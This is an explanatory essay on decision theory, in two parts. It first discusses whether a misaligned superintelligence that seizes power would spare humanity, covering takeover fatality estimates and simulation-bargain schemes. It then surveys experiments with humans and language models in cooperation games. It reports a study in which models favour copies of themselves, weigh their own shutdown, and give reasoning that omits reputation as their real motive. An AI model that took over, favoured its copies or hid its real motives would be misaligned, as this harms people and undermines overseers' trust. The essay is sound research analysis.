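Dai thought Yudkowsky was partly to blame for the misunderstanding that Soares was correcting. In their earlier debate, Yudkowsky had argued that smart players wouldn't defect on rounds that nobody else can observe, because less intelligent players would foresee a policy of defecting and defect too. Dai took this to mean that humans could cooperate with a superintelligence in a one-shot dilemma, where humans would cooperate by building it and it would cooperate by treating them well.

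Yudkowsky replied some fifteen years after the original exchange. He said that by less intelligent players he meant players who couldn't calculate which rounds would be private, but could otherwise simulate their partners faithfully. He did not mean humans, and he apologised for the confusion. Dai quoted an old comment in which Yudkowsky seemed to be discussing Dai's own attempt to predict a smart player. Yudkowsky also doubted that he had ever called such agents friendly to each other, rather than good at coordinating with each other "and not so with us".

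The record partly supports both of them. Dai's quotation does seem to be about a human. But in the discussion of Alice and Bob, Yudkowsky also wrote that a human sense of honour differs from cooperating only if the partner's cooperation depends on one's own, and that an agent following timeless decision theory would therefore defect against people who relied on honour. Soares said something close to this thirteen years later. Yudkowsky's confidence that humans could predict such an agent seems to have changed.

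Another participant argued that building a superintelligence isn't like a prisoner's dilemma, because humans can't make their choice depend on the AI's. Dai objected that the original dilemma was designed to prevent players from doing this, and that Yudkowsky had added the possibility of conditioning on a partner's choice by simulation or logic. Dai was right about the definition. A player who can't condition on the other's choice has a reason to defect, but is still in a prisoner's dilemma.

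### Asking for very little

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, complained that Soares spends most of his essay arguing against the idea that humans could get half the universe. Greenblatt thinks an AI might still spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what existing humans want, and that this could be enough to keep them alive.

In the inequality, a smaller x does make the bargain easier to keep. If humans ask for a tenth and release honest AIs 60% of the time and cheats 50% of the time, honesty still gives an AI a larger expected share, 0.54 compared with 0.5. If they ask for a billionth, the two probabilities need to differ by only about one part in a billion.

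Soares had anticipated this. He puts a single star system at about 10⁻²⁴ of what a superintelligence could reach, and thinks that it could become confident enough to refuse to give up even that. It could study human brains and the records of what its keepers examined, and establish that they never looked in the right place. He compares the evidence it would need to about 75 coin tosses (80 would be more exact). On his account, what matters is whether people would have acted differently towards this particular AI if it had been honest. They may be somewhat better at approving good AIs than bad ones in general, but that is irrelevant to this question.

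In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares adds that survivors could be dangerous because they might build a second superintelligence. An AI that spared them would then also have to guard against a rival. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as arguing that if companies build AI that is smarter than humans at everything, it will end life on Earth.

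Greenblatt gave his own estimates during the debate about the book, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If AIs that don't share their developers' aims seized effectively all power, he thinks there is about a 25% chance that humans would go extinct, and he expects about half of all people to die on average. Sparing people would mainly delay the AIs' industrial expansion, probably by less than a month. He estimates that this delay would lose them well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually control, and he thinks there is about an 85% chance that they would have at least some small motivation to accept that loss.

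One possible motive is that the AIs care slightly about humans. A commenter objected that caring slightly about something doesn't usually mean spending a slight share of your budget on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents doesn't spend 1% of their fruit money on apples. Likewise, if preserving the Earth requires giving up a galaxy, an AI that would get more satisfaction from the galaxy will take the galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he meant caring about humans enough to give up whatever preserving them requires, and that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. But people who refuse do so out of sympathy or moral scruples, so the reply works only if the AI has something like a positive w or a scruple of its own.

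The other source is compensation that somebody else might give the AI for leaving humans alone. This could work even if the AI cared only about paperclips.

### Payment from worlds where humanity succeeds

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) contains the most detailed proposal of this kind. Suppose humans somewhere build a superintelligence that does share their values, and come to control a large part of the universe. They could then run many simulations of societies that are about to build AI. In some of these, a hostile AI takes over. If it leaves the humans free on Earth, and commits itself to continuing to do so before it can find out whether it is in a simulation, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms the humans, or starts testing for a simulation before making that commitment, it can expect at most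 a server to run on.

A young AI that has just taken over therefore has to consider where it is. Let c be the probability that it is in such a simulation. Sparing the humans gains it ten planets if it is, and loses it one planet if it isn't, so sparing them is better when:

10c > 1 − c

This holds if c is above 1/11. The same reasoning applies to a chooser in Newcomb's problem who might be the predictor's simulation, and an AI that follows CDT can accept it.

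This avoids Soares's fourth premise. Present-day humans don't have to read the AI's mind, because their successful counterparts have superintelligent helpers who can check whether it has bound itself. They also don't have to define a good future, because they only ask the AI to leave people alone. Soares had argued that agents following FDT would ignore threats, but according to Matolcsi the scheme isn't a threat, because the simulators never make an AI worse off than if they had left it alone.

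The AI may have to give up more than a planet to spare humans. Matolcsi estimates that if sparing them delayed its expansion by a year, it could lose up to a hundred-millionth of the resources within its reach, and the simulators would have to offer correspondingly more. He also accepts that the scheme wouldn't stop an AI from killing huge numbers of people during the takeover if that made its victory more certain.

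Lucius Bushnaq objected that a hostile AI that won could also run simulations, in which nobody rewards a young AI for sparing humans. If hostile AIs win more often than humans do, their simulations could outnumber the human ones while using fewer resources. Matolcsi agreed that this would work among ideal reasoners, but thought that the first AI to take over might not be one. He also pointed out that the number of simulations matters less than how much each side offers the young AI. Some humans would give many planets to save one Earth, and an AI that values every planet equally has no reason to offer more.

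Without the simulations, the proposal becomes a trade between possible outcomes. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics holds that the universe constantly splits into branches. Humans could make paperclips in the branches where they succeed, in return for a maximiser sparing the Earth in the branches where it wins. If the branches where humans succeed have b times the total weight of those where the maximiser wins, humans must give more than 1/b times what the maximiser gives up by sparing the Earth. If humans succeed in a fifth of the branches, b is 1/4 and they must give more than four planets for each one spared. If b is one in a billion, they must give more than a billion planets, which would still be a small fraction of what they owned.

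Soares thinks b could be far smaller. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance may just not know whether the present situation leads to success or failure, and nearly all the branches that start from it may end the same way. If success would take 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, b is about 2⁻⁷⁵, and he reckons the survivors couldn't buy back a single star with everything they had.

Greenblatt replied that quantum events affect which people are born. If one researcher's work lowers the risk by even one part in ten billion, and a single such event could decide whether that researcher exists, then the chance of success must be far higher than 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares agreed that this was probably true of branches that separated fifty years ago. But the earlier the branches separated, the less the survivors resemble the people who need rescuing, and the greater the number of doomed populations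 they have to choose between.

Matolcsi then proposed a bet, and while they worked out the terms, he persuaded Soares that two of Soares's objections were mistaken. Soares conceded that the share of distant civilisations that would pay because of a binding agreement isn't vanishingly small. He still finds it more natural to imagine aliens buying the stored minds of dead humans from the AI, mostly out of kindness. He thinks this gives people reason to expect a future that is strange but not necessarily pleasant.

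Dai's simpler objection was that nothing anyone does today would bind the people who would have to contribute. Matolcsi had promised to contribute if he lived to see such a future. Dai compared this to a child vowing to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honour such a vow if it covered only a hundred-millionth of his fortune. Oliver Habryka added that these trades can only multiply whatever success humanity has elsewhere. If humans fail everywhere, nobody can contribute unless more competent aliens step in.

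Others have kept looking for ways to influence the AI's expectations. Soares had written that reality contains far more computing power than any simulation, so a superintelligence could recognise reality by, for instance, solving problems that only a huge computer could solve. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* answers that simulators might alter what appears to be true in mathematics and logic, which would remove this evidence. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes sending a message into space that asks aliens to treat an AI better if it has treated its creators well. This would give a maximiser a reputation to protect, so its dealings with humans would no longer be a one-shot game.

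### Alien values and unequal prediction

To see which of these obstacles come from the maximiser's values, suppose its partner is another superintelligence that wants staples and is equally good at reading minds. Soares expects these two to cooperate, for the same reason that two readable programs can.

Suppose instead that the humans face a selfish person with a superintelligence's abilities. The humans could easily explain what they wanted. The person might have little use for a billionth galaxy, and so give one up more readily than a maximiser that values every paperclip equally. But the humans still couldn't tell whether the person's promises were sincere, and the person could still hide a plan to cheat. The fourth premise of Soares's argument is therefore about the partner's abilities, and would apply even if its desires were ordinary.

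Alien values also make it harder to specify what humans want in the bargain, and harder for humans in other branches to guess what to offer, since the AI that won might want gold obelisks instead of paperclips. They also remove the sympathy that might have led a powerful partner to spare people without any bargain.

The maximiser's ability to predict humans doesn't make up for their inability to predict it. It may know for certain that they would keep their side, but that gives it no reason to keep its own unless their choice depends on what it will do. It would therefore need a way to let much weaker minds predict it. One possibility is to design a simpler successor and prove how it would behave, since checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. Soares describes a version in which humans keep the maximiser switched off unless it produces the code of a new AI that they can see would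 devote 0.1% of the universe to paperclips and the rest to what humans value. The maximiser would get some paperclips instead of none, and nobody would have to trust it, but the humans would have to be able to check the code.

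## What people and language models do in these games

Experiments can help show whether players cooperate out of sympathy or because they expect their partner's choice to match their own. One method is to tell a player what their partner chose before the player decides. The player's own choice is then no longer evidence about the partner's, so anyone who was cooperating for that reason should stop. A sympathetic player still has a reason to cooperate, because the partner still gains from it.

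### People who know what their partner did

In *Thinking Through Uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had eighty Princeton undergraduates play a series of games on a computer for points worth money, facing a different person each time. In the prisoner's dilemmas, mutual cooperation typically paid 75 points each and mutual defection 30. If only one player defected, the defector got 85 and the cooperator 25. Students usually chose without knowing the other player's move, but in some rounds the computer revealed it first.

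| What the student knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The partner had defected | 3% |
| The partner had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the partner's move | 37% |

Sympathy, as measured by w, explains little of this. With these payoffs, a player needs a w above 1/5 to cooperate with a cooperator, but only above 1/11 to cooperate with a defector. Anyone sympathetic enough to cooperate with a known cooperator should therefore also cooperate with a known defector, but hardly anyone did. Most of the 16% seem to have been returning a favour.

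Returning favours doesn't explain the 37% either. A student who would defect against either a known cooperator or a known defector gains by defecting in both cases, so sympathy and fairness give that student no reason to cooperate when the move is unknown. Even if the 3% and the 16% were different students, they would account for only 19 of the 37 percentage points. The other 18 must come from students who cooperated only because they didn't know the other player's move.

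A follower of EDT would do the same if they thought the two choices had more than a 4/7 chance of matching. Shafir and Tversky instead attributed the behaviour to "quasi-magical thinking", meaning that people act as if their choice could influence the partner's without really believing that it can. They thought the students would have defected if they had considered the partner's two possible choices one at a time.

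Later experiments found the same pattern, but less strongly. In 2006, Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues reported cooperation rates of 9% when players knew the other had defected, 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 34% when they didn't know. Shu Li and John Taplin had found rates of 17%, 34% and 40% in 2002. Everyone in that 40% might also have cooperated in one of the other two conditions, so the share of people who cooperate only under uncertainty is hard to estimate.

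Shafir and Tversky also gave students a version of Newcomb's problem. One box held 20 points, and the other held 250 points or nothing, depending on what a computer program had predicted from the student's earlier choices. The students read that 92% of people who took only the second box had found the points there, compared with 17% of those who took both. On those figures, taking only the second box earns 230 points on average, and taking both earns 62.5. Sixty-five percent of the students took only the second box. Sympathy can't be the reason, since the program gained nothing from their choice. Many people evidently act on a correlation, whether or not they could justify it.

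### Language models with no information about their partner

Language models have now played these games far more often than people have. An early comparison, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), found that OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, cooperated less than GPT-4o, which does not. It did so in both the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game, where one player decides how much to give another. Because the recipient makes no choice that the giver's could correlate with, the dictator game result suggests that o1 was less generous, and not just less inclined to expect a matching choice.

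Reasoning no longer makes much difference in one-shot dilemmas. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect with or without it. People cooperate in about 37% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, according to meta-analyses cited in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026).

Models behave very differently when the game is repeated. Affonso had 25 models play repeated games against each other and against fixed strategies. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The last round is the most informative because nobody can punish a defection there. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and then never in round ten, so it seems to have cooperated earlier to build a reputation. Claude Opus 4.6 still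 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20% for people.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that they may not have applied the reasoning for defecting in the last round. A third possibility is fairness, since a model may cooperate because its partner treated it well in the previous nine rounds. The last round of a long game is therefore a poor test of how a model would play a single round with a stranger.

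Details that should be irrelevant can also change the results. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number doesn't change a player's reasons, but *More at Stake* (2026) found that it affects how models behave in repeated dilemmas. When no payoff was above 1, all five models in the study cooperated more after an instruction to be selfish than after an instruction to be cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more after the cooperative instruction. A single cooperation rate is therefore weak evidence of a model's motives.

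### Telling models how similar they are

The most direct test of correlation uses the running game. Kundu and colleagues told nine models to maximise their own points and gave them a similarity score, which varied from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. They explained in the prompt that the score measured how similarly the two players reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. They also told the models that each player was independently trying to maximise its own points and that the partner saw the same information. Each model answered with a probability of cooperating, and they sampled each decision ten times.

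| Model | Similarity not mentioned | As the score rises |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Defects | Switches sharply to full cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Defects | Moves gradually to full cooperation |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Defects | Moves to full cooperation |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defects | Reaches 70% cooperation at a score of 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects | Always defects |
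| GPT-4o | Mixes the two acts | Cooperates slightly more |

The six models in the first three rows all defected at a score of 0% and began to cooperate fully at scores between 60% and 80%. With ten samples, Claude Haiku's 70% has a margin of error of roughly 15 points, but its fall to zero is too large to be due to chance.

Claude Haiku's written reasoning helps explain the fall. At 80%, it sometimes calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, and cooperated. At 100%, it made Binmore's objection to Hofstadter, that both players would see that defecting dominates and so both would defect. GPT-5.4 mini argued the same. Both models accepted that the partner would reason identically but still compared the options while holding the partner's choice fixed, as a causal theorist would.

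A switch somewhere between 60% and 80% doesn't show how a model understood the score. EDT's threshold is 50% if the score is the chance that the partner copies the player's choice, and 75% if it is the chance that their choices match.

Another experiment helps to show which interpretation the models used. Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 and then to 10, while keeping the payoff for defecting alone 1 higher. This lowers the thresholds for cooperating to 20% and 10% on the copying interpretation, but only to 60% and 55% on the matching interpretation. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every time once the score reached a level somewhere between 10% and 30%. They therefore seem to have assumed that a partner who didn't copy them would defect, as they did in many of their written calculations.

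Gemini also came closer to the theory when it reasoned for longer. At the highest reasoning setting, it defected when the similarity score was below 50% and cooperated when it was above, which matches the similarity equilibrium. Multiplying all the payoffs by three or ten made no real difference to any of the five models in this part of the study. This differs from the result in *More at Stake*, perhaps because the score gave the models a definite calculation to do.

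### Whether the models had good reason to cooperate

A score could also make a model feel closer to its partner and so care more about it. To check the motive, Kundu and colleagues had another language model search the models' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising its own payoff was an important consideration in every model's reasoning at every score. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. Appeals to the players' combined welfare were mostly absent.

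This is good evidence that expected correlation, rather than sympathy, produced the cooperation. But the prompt included an instruction to maximise one's own points, which discourages sympathy much as Yudkowsky's paperclip story does. Without that instruction, both might have contributed. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation doesn't distinguish between them, because the sympathy a player needs falls to 1/5 and 1/10, the same values as the similarity needed.

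The models also inferred a correlation too easily. In one condition, they were told that the score came from two sequences of coin tosses that an outside process had assigned to the players, regardless of their answers. Such a score is not evidence of how the partner reasons. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated at high scores anyway. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised the score as noise, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it was 100%. Kundu and colleagues compare this to a study in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

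Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told that somebody had computed a similarity score but not what it was. When the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar (for example, 20% different instead of 80% similar), Claude Haiku always defected, and Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero. A player who was only calculating expected payoffs would treat the two descriptions alike.

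Having more players also made cooperation harder. In a three-player game, each player could contribute one unit, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. A player who contributes loses half a unit after getting their own share back, but gains half a unit for each partner who also contributes. In theory, a similarity above 50% is therefore enough to make contributing worthwhile, as in the running game. Only Gemini contributed at high rates when similarity was 60% or more. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether.

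In most of these tests, the experimenters made up the similarity scores. They also computed real scores for five models by comparing the models' answers on four sets of questions, then had the models play each other. Agreement on moral dilemmas led to an average payoff of 1.73, where 1 is mutual defection and 2 is mutual cooperation. Agreement on very hard academic questions was low and led to an average payoff of 1.02. When the models judged their own similarity after reading each other's answers and explanations, they usually rated it highly, and the average payoffs were between 1.55 and 1.73.

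However, a pair's average payoff can be the same whether or not one model exploits the other. If Gemini cooperates because of a high similarity score and GPT-5.4 mini defects, Gemini gets 0 and GPT-5.4 mini gets 3, for an average of 1.5. GPT-5.4 mini defects at every score, so a partner that cooperates because the two are similar will get 0. Agreement about moral dilemmas is useful evidence only if it predicts whether the partner will also cooperate when the two are similar.

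Players might do better with evidence of how their partner plays. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues gave models complete records of earlier play instead of a score. The records showed either the two players' past games with each other or how each had played against the same computer-controlled opponents. The second kind could work for strangers, because two players can face the same opponents without having played each other. A model can also use a full record to predict its partner in ways other than by similarity, so similarity may not be why it cooperates. For that reason, Kundu and colleagues showed their players only the score.

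Za and colleagues based their finding about correlated strangers on seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. They also found that telling models to be "rational" had opposite effects in different model families. This would happen if some models took rationality to mean following the dominance argument and others took it to mean reasoning as Hofstadter does.

### What models think about Newcomb's problem

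Researchers also ask models about decision theory directly. Epoch AI, a research group, describes a test called DTBench, most of which Oesterheld wrote. Of its 537 multiple-choice questions, 407 have objectively correct answers. Some of these ask what a particular theory recommends in a given case. The other 130 ask for the model's own view, for instance on whether to take one box.

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues found that models which did better on the first kind of question, and on general tests of ability, were more likely to favour one-boxing. According to Kundu and colleagues, Anthropic reported in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that more capable models also had more favourable attitudes to EDT.

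Models with these attitudes may be closer to FDT, which disagrees with EDT about the smoking lesion. A forum post, *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, tested models from early 2026 on that problem and Newcomb's, and the models took one box and chose to smoke. Those choices fit FDT better than standard EDT, and they don't fit CDT. But the models may have learned the most popular answer to each problem separately.

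The trend towards one-boxing among models does not show that one-boxing is right. Decision theorists also understand the problem well, and most of them favour taking both boxes. Models may favour one-boxing because arguments for it were more common in their training text, or because their developers rewarded that kind of answer. The trend is more useful for predicting how AI systems will behave. If capable systems increasingly take correlations into account, two of them are more likely to cooperate in a one-shot dilemma, provided that each can tell that the other reasons this way.

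However, models that favour one-boxing when asked may still defect when nobody mentions similarity, as nearly all of them do in the running game. These responses can be consistent, since EDT recommends both one-boxing and defecting against a stranger whose choice is only weakly related to one's own.

### Models that give something away

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tried to separate concern for others from self-interest by removing the partner's choice. They told a model that it was one of many on a platform where each model paid 10 credits a round to keep running and would be shut down if its balance fell below zero. The model then chose how to divide tasks and credits between itself and another model. In the basic version, the other model would never learn of the decision or face the same question, so the first had little reason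 to expect anything in return.

One study tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1, and varied how the other model was described. Claude Fable valued credits for nearly every other model as much as its own, and would even accept its own shutdown to keep the other model running. Both sides use credits, so w has a clear meaning here, and Fable's was about 1. If that carried over to the game used as this report's main example, Fable would cooperate even with a partner that was certain to defect.

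GPT-5.6 Sol was more selective, valuing another model's credits as much as its own if the prompt called the other model its "continuation" or its "fork", or said that the two had similar goals. The continuation and fork prompts were otherwise identical, and both said that the other model shared everything GPT-5.6 Sol had read so far. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown to give a continuation 10,000 extra credits, and almost never did so for a fork. The other model was equally predictable and useful in both cases. Perrault and Wilder infer that GPT-5.6 Sol cared more about a model that seemed closer to itself.

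Another condition tested whether models were relying on a correlation between their own choices and their copies' choices. The prompt told models that the situation would be repeated many times under different conditions, and that success meant a high average number of credits. Models that expected their copies to choose as they did would have had good reason to be generous to them. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM became more selfish instead. Only Fable began to favour its own copies over other models, as an agent might if it expected its copies to match its choices.

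The experiment also tested the effect of reputation. When the prompt said that future partners would see the model's choices, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM gave more away, while Fable hardly changed. GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations often didn't mention reputation even when it had clearly affected the choice. Sympathy may likewise have affected choices in Kundu and colleagues' study without appearing in the reasoning they collected, at least for models whose developers release only summaries of their reasoning.

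These were simulated choices about fictional credits, and GLM mentioned being in a test or simulation in 19% of its answers to the basic version. Perrault and Wilder warn that changing the wording or the role a model is asked to play can greatly alter its behaviour. They offer the experiment mainly as a method for studying future models, whose dispositions they expect to be more stable.

Their results for partners with different goals are the closest to the paperclip case. GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits less when they went to a different model without similar goals. It may have cared less about such a model, or it may have valued a like-minded model only because that model would spend its credits on things GPT-5.6 Sol also wanted. In one version, the other model spent its spare credits on playing video games, which language models tend to regard as unproductive. Even Fable was more willing to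 let that model be shut down.

Perrault and Wilder propose setting a partner's rewards against the model's own to distinguish concern for the partner from shared goals. A model that cares about its copy should keep helping it, whereas one that helped only because they wanted the same things should stop. They also suggest training models to want a fictional currency, so that experimenters know what the models are trying to get. Two models trained to want different currencies would be a better stand-in for humans and a paperclip maximiser than two models told to collect points, though both would still have learned to reason from human writing.
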